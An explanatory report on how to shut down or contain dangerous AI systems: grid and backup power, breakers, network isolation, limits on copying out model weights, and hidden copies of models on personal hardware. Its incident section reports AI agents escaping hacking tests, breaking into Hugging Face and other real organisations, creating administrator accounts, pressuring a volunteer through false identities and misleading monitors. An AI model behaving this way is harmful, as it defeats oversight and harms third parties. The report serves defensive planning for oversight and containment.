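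But a site with gas turbines may also have backup diesel generators. Vantage, a data-centre company, built a gas plant for its site in Sterling, Virginia, after Dominion told it to expect a wait of up to three years for grid power. Virginia DEQ (2026) records that the company also applied to install 40 diesel generators of 2.75 MW each, or 110 MW in all. Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* reports that the site's main supply failed on 16 July 2026 and the diesels ran for almost 24 hours. When a neighbour complained, the head of DEQ replied that the agency had no authority to stop the generators during the emergency.

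On-site power can also make a data centre easier to stop. A change in demand that would barely affect a large grid can disrupt a small group of turbines. Occam Edge cites modelling by the equipment maker Vertiv in which protection systems disconnected the load on the generators if it changed faster than about 1% per second. To keep running after losing a turbine, the site needs storage in the servers that responds within milliseconds, a UPS that responds in under a second, large batteries that respond within seconds and spare turbines that start within minutes. If any of these is too small, the computers may lose power. Axios reports that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate programme, went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

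Some AI data centres have no backup power for their chips, so a grid cut would stop those chips almost immediately. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site in Atlanta where the company chose a very reliable grid connection and left out on-site generators and UPS systems for its AI chips. Microsoft expects the power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, and says the design saves money and construction time.

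The Atlanta site is an exception to the Virginia pattern. Data centres have backup power because their customers cannot tolerate an interruption, but a training run can, since it already recovers from a fault every few hours. If more companies make Microsoft's choice, cutting the grid supply will work better against large training sites than against the ordinary data centres that could serve a finished model. Officials therefore need to know what backup each building has before they rely on a grid cut.

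### Does running on backup satisfy the Texas law?

Texas has gone furthest in preparing to disconnect large data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which the governor signed in June 2025, is meant to protect the grid when electricity runs short. It does not mention dangerous AI, but it requires some of the equipment that a deliberate cut would use.

The law has three main provisions on reducing demand:

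- **Forced disconnection.** Before a new customer connects to the high-voltage grid, its utility must have a protocol, and any equipment it needs, for cutting that customer's load when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. This applies to loads connected after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial and natural-gas facilities.
- **Use of backup.** New sites above a threshold, normally 75 MW, must disclose any backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. Once the grid operator has used nearly all its other reserves, it can have such a site "either deploy the customer’s on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load".
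- **Paid reductions.** Sites of at least 75 MW can sell a promise to reduce their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

Moving to backup power satisfies the second provision, because the text offers it as an alternative to reducing the load. Utility Dive reports that this also counts under the paid scheme. For forced disconnection, the law requires that the utility be able to disconnect the load from the grid, but it does not require the customer to switch off its own generators. A data centre could therefore lose its grid supply, start its diesel generators and keep every chip running without breaking this law.

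The state's utility commission applied these rules on 23 July 2026, when it approved a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. The grid operator should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, said that such a project "now essentially requires full backup capacity", meaning enough to run off the grid for a meaningful period. Talley called this an untested assumption. If it is right, a rule that makes data centres easier to disconnect will also lead their owners to buy backup generators, which make disconnection less effective.

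The disclosure rule may be more useful than the breakers in a loss of control. In Texas, the utility and the grid operator will know which new large sites have substantial backup power, so they can predict where cutting grid power would work. Sites that never connect to the grid generally fall outside the grid operator's connection process, according to Utility Dive, although they may still have to register with the state.

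### Is grid disconnection worth preparing?

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", even in the case where it should work best, against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They point to the problem of backup power and also doubt that US officials could lawfully order the cut quickly enough.

The evidence on backup power supports the conclusion that cutting the grid connection alone is too slow a way to stop a conventional data centre. The site would keep running for days, giving the hacking agent in the example time to do more harm. The conclusion is too pessimistic for sites like Microsoft's in Atlanta. It also applies only to the grid connection, so it does not rule out cutting the power inside the building.

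Supporters of energy controls reply that a weak measure can still help if it fails for different reasons from the others. An AI system that has taken over a company's software may have defeated the monitoring, the access controls and the shutdown command together. To keep its electricity as well, it would have to deal with breakers, engines, fuel deliveries and the people who maintain them. Planning for all this might delay the system or expose it.

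How far that holds depends on how people operate the equipment. Utilities open many of their breakers over computer networks, and data centres use networked software to run their generators and cooling. An intruder in those networks could block or reverse a cut. In December 2015, attackers broke into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the supply within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Energy controls therefore offer the most independence where somebody can work them on site without a computer.

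Even at a conventional site, cutting grid power is useful when combined with other steps. Staff inside can stop the generators and open the UPS output, which halts the chips. Opening the substation breaker then makes it harder for anyone inside to turn the chips back on. If the staff refuse to help, cutting grid power and stopping fuel deliveries still limit how long the site can run at full load.

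### Offline breakers close to the chips

Some proposed cut-offs do not rely on software. Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, suggests fitting simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, to the power inputs of every significant data centre, internet provider and mobile carrier. Once a week, at the same time worldwide, every breaker would cut the power unless a human operator at that site had intervened in the preceding three hours. Rosenfeld hopes that AI systems aware of the breakers would hesitate to eliminate the people who keep the power on.

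Keeping the breakers offline is sensible, because an intruder cannot reach them through a network. But a breaker on a building's grid input sits upstream of the batteries and generators, so tripping it would only start the backup supply. The breaker would have to sit after the UPS, or the site would need another breaker for every backup source.

The weekly automatic trip helps mainly when operators are absent, incapacitated or unwilling to take responsibility for a shutdown, and even then the system may run for up to a week before the trip cuts the power. Operators who recognise an emergency can open the breaker at once, and those who have noticed nothing wrong will reset the trip as usual.

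Mistakes would be frequent. If 10,000 sites took part and each operator missed one reset in 1,000, ten sites would lose power needlessly every week, and some would be carrying phone calls or hospital data. Rosenfeld also proposes starting with cryptographically protected software switches while the hardware is being developed, but these would lack the main advantage of an offline breaker.

A more modest design would leave out the weekly deadline and the telephone networks, and put a hand-operated cut-off after the UPS in large AI data centres only. Manufacturers already sell breakers that open when a control voltage disappears. One wire could carry that voltage to every breaker in a building, so a person could open them all by breaking the circuit at a single point.

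The number of breakers depends on the kind of UPS. A 100 MW site with central units of 2 to 5 MW needs about 20 to 50 breakers, plus extra ones for spare units. If the site instead has batteries of 3 to 4 kW in the racks, it has about 25,000 to 33,000 of them, and each would need its own way of switching off. It would be much cheaper to require this when a company designs the racks than to add it later.

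The breakers must also stay open. Many large breakers have motors that let an operator close them remotely, so the design should leave these out and require someone to unlock and close each breaker by hand. Ideally, the people who hold the keys would not take instructions through the data centre's computers, where an AI system could imitate a manager.

Owners would object to a design in which one broken wire can shut down a $1 billion data centre. Adding a second wire, and having the breakers open only when both lose voltage, would make accidental shutdowns less likely, but anyone who wanted to shut the building down would then have to break both wires. Regular tests would also cost money, because a realistic test shuts down chips that are in use. A company could schedule the tests during maintenance, one section of the building at a time, and an inspector could check during the same visit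 that no cable bypasses the breakers.

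## Does disconnecting a facility contain the AI inside it?

Disconnecting a data centre from its networks leaves the chips, cooling and storage running. If staff close every link, the model inside can keep calculating but can't reach anything beyond the building. Backup power doesn't prevent this isolation, because batteries and generators can't replace a network. The machines also keep the records investigators need.

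Disconnecting a facility contains the AI inside it, but the AI can still change files or interfere with other computers on the site's internal network. Isolation gives people time to shut the AI down, which they have to do before anyone reconnects the building.

### Degrees of isolation

An outside connection can let an AI system receive new instructions, act on other people's computers and send out a copy of its weights. The table shows how far each level of isolation prevents this if the barrier works.

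| Degree of isolation | New instructions | Outside actions | Copying of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered connection, open only to approved addresses | Only from approved addresses | Only through approved services | Only to approved addresses |
| No direct connection, but an internal service fetches approved files | Only inside the fetched files | None | None |
| One-way link into the building | Can still arrive | None over the network | None over the network |
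| No outside link, known as an air gap | Only if somebody carries them in | Only through people on site | Only if somebody carries a copy out |

A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Software can't reverse it, because the receiving end has no equipment to send light back. A filter, by contrast, is usually a program with a list of rules, and an intruder who takes over the program can change the rules.

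Staff can also disconnect the machines inside the building from one another. This limits the damage from one compromised machine and keeps AI agents from sharing what they find. It also stops any model that is too large for one machine, because the chips running it have to exchange data constantly.

Disconnecting a facility disrupts some kinds of work more than others. Air-gapping a site that serves a chatbot to the public ends the service. A training site can do much of its work without the internet, although developers often want models to practise with web pages and online tools.

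### How long does it take to copy the weights?

Cutting a link stops the weights from leaving only if it happens before the copy is complete. If the file has W bytes and the link sends B bits a second, copying takes

t = 8W / B

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, is 8 × 10¹² bits. The table assumes that the copy can use the whole link.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied after one hour |
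|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 45% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 0.45% |

Suppose staff need an hour to notice the copying and close a 10-gigabit link. By then, the copy will have been complete for 47 minutes, and reducing the response time to 20 minutes through training and better alarms would still not stop it. But if the company had already limited outbound traffic to 100 megabits per second, less than 5% of the file would have been copied after an hour, and staff would have another 21 hours before the copy was complete. A limit set in advance can therefore matter more than a fast disconnection, and it works before anyone has noticed a problem.

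Sending text takes little network capacity. A site that sends answers to 10,000 people at once, at 200 characters per second each, uses about 16 megabits per second, and a limit slightly above that would hardly affect users. With a million simultaneous users, the site needs 1.6 gigabits per second. A terabyte copy of the AI could leave in under an hour and a half if it used all of that capacity. A limit on total traffic therefore protects a popular service less. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the computing environments that hold its model weights.

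The limit has to cover the building's combined traffic, since a file can leave in pieces from many machines. It also has to allow for compression. Storing each number in the model with 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time from 22 hours to five and a half.

Limiting bandwidth does much less to stop instructions and attacks. A command may be only a few hundred characters long, so it passes through a slow link almost as quickly as through a fast one.

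### Which paths does a disconnection have to cover?

A large data centre usually has connections from several carriers, whose cables enter the building at different points so that one accident can't sever them all. Its owner may also have private fibre to other sites. In a shared data centre, customers can run cables directly to one another, so one customer's machines may be able to reach outside networks through another customer's connection.

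Radio links are easier to overlook. A satellite dish may serve as a backup, and engineers often install mobile modems to reach the equipment when the main network fails. Cooling and power systems sometimes have separate connections for their manufacturers. Staff also bring in phones, laptops and storage drives.

If staff cut four 100-gigabit links but miss a mobile modem that can send 50 megabits per second, they remove more than 99.9% of the site's capacity, and copying a terabyte takes 44 hours instead of 20 seconds. But an AI agent could receive instructions through the modem or use it to attack another company. Staff are also more likely to miss a path when a site has many. If there are ten paths and staff have a 95% chance of closing each one, independently of the others, they have only about a 60% chance of closing all ten.

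A government-ordered disconnection is even harder, because each private party on Colgan and colleagues' ladder controls only some of the paths.

Data can still leave an air-gapped facility through removable media and people. Someone who takes a one-terabyte drive to an office half an hour away moves data at an average of 4.4 gigabits per second. Data can also enter by these routes. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the program most likely reached them on infected USB drives.

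Disconnection can also lock out the people who run a facility. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Engineers couldn't reach the equipment remotely and had to go to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. A separate emergency connection would let staff keep remote control, but it would also have to be closed to contain an AI inside the facility.

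### How OpenAI's models left a test environment

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began on machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI was using them to test how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the machines had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal service. That service, which many test machines shared, was connected to the internet.

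The timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices disallowed access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop. |
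| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the package service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
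| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks all outbound traffic from the research machines. |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the model family mainly responsible and locked away the weights. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running and shuts it down. |

The alert that led to the shutdown came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first got it. Slow detection explains only part of the delay, because staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know the agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The leaders cut off the service, repaired it and reconnected it, and the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

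Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. At OpenAI, staff ended the tests, cut outbound traffic and then shut down the models. Cutting traffic before shutting down the models was useful because OpenAI took nine days after the cut to find the last running version, even though it controlled the machines. Finding copies on computers that nobody is watching would be harder.

Even with a bandwidth limit of 100 megabits per second, nearly 12 terabytes could leave in eleven days. Preventing a single terabyte from leaving in that time would require a limit below about 8.4 megabits per second, which may be practical for a test environment but not for a busy public service.

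OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate came after the company had studied the incident, so it doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of attack.

### What other testers disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests with an outside firm, Irregular. The tests were meant to be offline, and the models were told they were. A set-up mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

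The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 23 and 24 July by searching its records. In August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Nobody cut a connection in time to interrupt the attacks, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one case the model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

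Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the problem was hard to notice. It arose in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when the test is going as planned. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. Irregular paused the tests and fixed the environment.

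The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

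AISI had also separated the test machines from its other systems. That barrier held, but no agent tried to get through it, so the incident is little evidence of its strength. The agents did try to use people. One created false identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, but the staff of an isolated facility could face the same kind of pressure.

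Cutting the connection could not undo what agents had already done outside. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. By then, some later agents had found and reused accounts and files from earlier runs. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, and disconnecting the test machine during that time would not have taken the package down.

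AISI's alarm came from network traffic and did not depend on what the model wrote about its actions. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the incident with the malicious package, misled by the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. If a facility monitors its outbound traffic separately, a model's reasoning can't stop that check from raising an alarm.

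OpenAI's wider review found more cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that a model gained access to Australian government systems on 18 June. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure policy. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published a month later, notes that OpenAI rated two of the new cases critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

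### Preparing to isolate a facility

Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path before the tests could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Such a check requires a map of the facility's links. The map should record each link's capacity and owner, where it enters the building, who can close it and what stops working when it closes. Inspectors can compare the map with carriers' records, trace unknown cables and scan for radio transmitters. They would have to repeat the work whenever somebody adds a link.

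The cut-offs also need testing. During maintenance, staff can disconnect the site and have a test machine inside try to send data over every path, while colleagues outside try to reach it. They should also confirm that people on site can still log in, see which machines are running and open the doors. Pulling cables at a labelled panel is safer than changing network equipment settings, because an AI system with administrator access might undo the change. On 19 July, agents had gained that level of access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

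Someone must also have the authority to keep the link closed. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also using its own models to automate tests of its network barriers and look for weaknesses. Automated tests are more useful than a single inspection because a software update or a new service can open a path that was previously closed.

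Isolation has drawbacks even when it works. OpenAI's stricter controls delayed its research, and Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Testers could meet part of that need by downloading tools in advance and keeping them on site.

Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and digital tokens that give access to accounts, can remain valid after a facility is disconnected. If an agent has already sent one to a computer elsewhere, staff have to revoke it. The facility needs a list of its accounts, including those that software created, and a way to cancel them from outside the building. The list should include the keys that issue new credentials, because an intruder holding one could replace whatever staff revoke. Giving each credential a lifetime of an hour instead of 90 days would limit the damage from any that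 staff miss.

Revoking credentials once may not be enough. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but on 20 July its staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Other companies have to act as well, because only they can cancel access to their own systems. When OpenAI sent Hugging Face the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

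## Can an AI keep running on hardware no one is watching?

Cutting off a data centre does not affect a copy of the model already running elsewhere. To run offline, a model needs its weights, a program to run them, a computer with enough memory, and electricity. Free programs for this are easy to install, and once the files are on the machine, the model no longer needs the internet. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, describes such a model writing a working web tool on an offline laptop.

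### Memory, speed and electricity

Memory is usually the tightest limit. The computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, because it reads them again for every piece of text it produces. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up

N × b / 8 bytes.

Developers often release weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to about 4. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes (GB), which a strong personal computer can hold. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the larger model needs at least seven of them, and in practice a server with eight.

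Real files are somewhat larger because compression leaves some numbers at higher precision. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that takes up 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB when compressed to about 5 bits per parameter. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

Memory also limits speed. A model writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters in English. If the computer reads all the weights once per token, its top speed is its memory read rate divided by the size of the weights. A machine that reads 500 GB a second can produce up to 29 tokens a second with a 17 GB model and 14 with a 35 GB one. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second from a 17 GB model on a high-end laptop and a small desktop machine, compared with 74 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet.

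Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. One Alibaba model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion, which makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs.

The table gives rough figures for four sizes of model. The largest is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when its Chinese developer announced it in July 2026, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

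| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it | Tokens per second | Power while working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 14 GB (about 17 GB in practice) | High-end laptop, or a PC with one large gaming card | 15–30 on the laptop | 100 watts for the laptop, 700 for the PC |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | PC with 64 GB of fast memory | Up to about 14 | 100–300 watts |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight 80 GB chips | Tens per reply, thousands across many replies at once | 10 kilowatts |
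| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | Three such servers, or one with the newest chips | Similar | 15–30 kilowatts |

Electricity is cheap at this scale. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), running a 100-watt laptop costs 36 cents a day, and running a 10-kilowatt server costs $36 a day. An ordinary wall socket cannot supply 10 kilowatts, but the circuit for a fast home car charger can.

### How good are the models that fit?

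In 2026, the best models that fit on one personal computer scored about as well as leading closed models from roughly six months to a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), published in April, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored the same at its medium reasoning setting. The smaller model did better on agent tasks but much worse on factual knowledge, because a model with fewer parameters stores fewer facts. An offline copy can't look up missing facts online, though someone could store an encyclopedia on the same drive.

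By August, a newer model of the same size scored close to much larger open ones. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Three other small models now rank above it on a different Artificial Analysis index, according to the firm's *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

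Small models compare less well on a different index. In *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a score of 144 to the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026. The best models had reached that score 11 months earlier, in March 2025. The highest score is now 173. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 29-point gap is about two years of progress at that rate. A hidden copy that nobody updates falls further behind as the best models improve.

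Test scores may also overstate the abilities of small models. Epoch AI estimated from 2025 data that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

Small models are slow, partly because they write so much reasoning before they answer. Willison waited 21 minutes for one drawing at the default setting. Turning off the reasoning cut the wait to just over two minutes but made the drawing worse. The programming blog Pedal Assist Coding reports that the same model took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on some work. Such models are still good enough for regular use. Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models locally, says he uses a 27-billion-parameter model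 almost daily for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Models that need a whole server trail the frontier by less. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB, so it fits on one eight-chip server. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

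In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) give a shorter average lag for the best open-weight models of any size. They caution that companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true gap is probably wider.

Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October 2026.

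The lag was longer when models had to chain many steps together. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as one from nearly seven months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence.

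### Weights that nobody can recall

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access over the internet, which is why Anthropic could withdraw its two models from everyone in June 2026. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could not do the same because it doesn't control the computers that hold the downloaded copies. Deleting the file from a website doesn't remove those copies.

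AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up several other controls. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it or repair its safeguards. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

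Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study the model's internal workings. A business can rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw, although this permanence also removes one way to stop a dangerous copy.

Before a closed model could run on unwatched hardware, its weights would have to leak, for example through a hacker or an employee. Limiting outbound traffic can make that much slower. Tests suggest that some AI agents can already copy themselves to other machines, and Colgan and colleagues write that some seem able to move quickly to almost any device. But a copy needs enough memory to run. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but one with a trillion parameters would need a server, which means it could run in far fewer places than a model small enough for a laptop.

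A harmful agent running on an open-weight model depends on the model's weights, its instructions, its record of what it has done and its stolen passwords. Removing the machines that hold these last three may be enough to end an incident. People don't have to delete every copy of the model, which thousands of people may have and use harmlessly. However, anyone could start another agent from the same weights.

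*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* emphasises preventing the spread of dangerous models. It rates restrictions on open release as technically ready. It gives its lowest rating to two alternatives that would allow a release with less risk: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks.

### How could investigators find a running copy?

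Each method of searching for a hidden copy works mainly against large or active systems.

| Method | What it can find | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip sales and shipments | Large purchases of data-centre chips | Chips sold before the register began, smuggled chips, gaming cards and laptops |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | People who rent many chips under false names | Stolen accounts, front companies and privately owned machines |
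| Power use | Sites that draw megawatts, or a server in a house | A server in a factory, or a laptop anywhere |
| Network traffic | Machines that attack others or send a lot of data | Machines that are offline or hide behind other people's computers |

A chip register is the most practical of these options for data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates tracking shipments through manufacturers as ready to use, but puts monitoring or restricting consumer computers in its lowest category. A register that covered laptops would have to follow millions of private sales and gifts. Chips that need a licence to run could be shut down without anyone finding them, but none are in use.

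Checking the identity of whoever rents the chips does not stop an AI that uses a genuine customer's account. In the example by Colgan and colleagues, the hacking agent created its credentials under the account of a real firm that the cloud provider had already verified. A check on unusual activity might have stopped it.

Power use can reveal a server in a house. A server drawing 10 kilowatts uses 240 kWh a day, about eight times as much as an average American home, and the electricity company's meter would record the jump. In a workshop that already runs heavy machines, the same load might go unnoticed. A laptop adds only 2.4 kWh a day, which is easy to mistake for extra heating or cooling when the weather changes.

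Investigators can trace an attack to an internet address and ask the network provider who was using it. But the address may belong to a hijacked router that relays traffic from elsewhere, perhaps from a country that does not cooperate. Software that recognises AI-written text could give further clues. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's wording, but someone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch it off.

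These methods are more useful once a copy acts. A model that stays offline leaves few traces, but it can't attack anyone over the internet. To steal money or break into a company, it has to send messages, log in to accounts or pay for services, and each of these can expose it. A dormant copy of the kind Gruetzemacher warns about is a harder problem, because it could wait on scattered devices until the search is over.

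An incomplete search may only delay the problem. If investigators find 99% of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten double every week, there will be more than 1,000 again after seven weeks. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that the usual way to stop something that spreads is to remove or protect the resources it uses to grow. Here that would mean repairing the security flaws through which copies enter new machines and closing the accounts that pay for them.

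The Conficker worm, a malicious program that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, shows how long it can take to remove unwanted software. A group of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses from which the worm was meant to receive instructions, which largely prevented its creators from using it but did not remove it from infected computers. Microsoft had published a fix before the worm appeared, yet was still detecting it on about 1.7 million computers in late 2011. An AI model would be easier to notice, because it takes up many gigabytes and slows down the computer, but it might not need outside instructions.

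### Does spreading out make an AI harder to stop?

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an emergency shutdown is technically fairly simple if the system is confined to data centres that people can locate, but would be much harder once copies have spread to personal computers or a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Finding the copies could then be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such a system at all.

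That assessment dates from July 2025, when models that ran on a laptop were much weaker. One of the paper's plans for a worldwide halt would ideally exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread or dangerous uses needed very little computing. The results from 2026 make that exemption harder to defend. Enforcing a halt on home computers would mean inspecting or restricting devices that people use for almost everything, and according to the paper, acting after a dangerous system is in use will require much more invasive measures.

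The paper suggests less drastic ways to slow the spread. Cloud, banking and online-work services could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent computers. Security teams could look for and fix weaknesses in advance. Governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to help a rogue AI, since a willing person can provide a copy of it with a computer, a bank account and a connection.

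Spreading an AI across many machines also weakens it. A large model can run across many home computers, but they have to exchange data for every token. Suppose a 500 GB model occupies 16 gaming PCs with 32 GB of graphics memory each. If every token passes through all 16 in turn and each step over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 0.8 seconds. The model would write about one word a second, and it would stop if one PC went offline without a spare to replace it or if someone cut the internet.

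Small models that each fit on one machine can keep running through an internet outage, but they can't exchange results or coordinate until the connection returns. They also take longer over each task. At 20 tokens a second, writing a million tokens takes about 14 hours, compared with less than four hours at 74 tokens a second. A thousand copies can work on separate tasks at once, but they can't complete one long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster.

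At $3 per chip-hour, renting an eight-chip server costs $576 a day, and an AI copy running on it stops when the payments stop or the provider closes the account. A hijacked computer is free, but its owner may notice the fan noise, turn it off at night or replace it. If 2% of the machines drop out each week and no new ones join, only about 35% remain after a year. To keep running, a copy has to keep finding new machines, which gives investigators more chances to detect it.

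A scattered copy can still do damage even if it is less capable than the original. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. On AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to the technology site TechInformed. The agencies still judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Kimi K3 is too big for a laptop, but a criminal group could afford to rent the hardware to run it.

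An AI spread across many small machines is better suited to some kinds of harm than others. Sending fraudulent messages or testing stolen passwords divides easily into small tasks that a slow model can handle. Training a more capable successor needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which investigators are much more likely to find. Shutting down these large sites would still limit how capable a scattered system could become, even if many small copies survived.

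### The laptop and the drone

A model on a laptop and an attack drone with its own guidance can both work without a signal. Waiting for the battery to run out may work against the drone, since the small one in the earlier example can fly for only 18 minutes, but not against a laptop with a working socket. The laptop can stay plugged in for years, and its power use looks ordinary.

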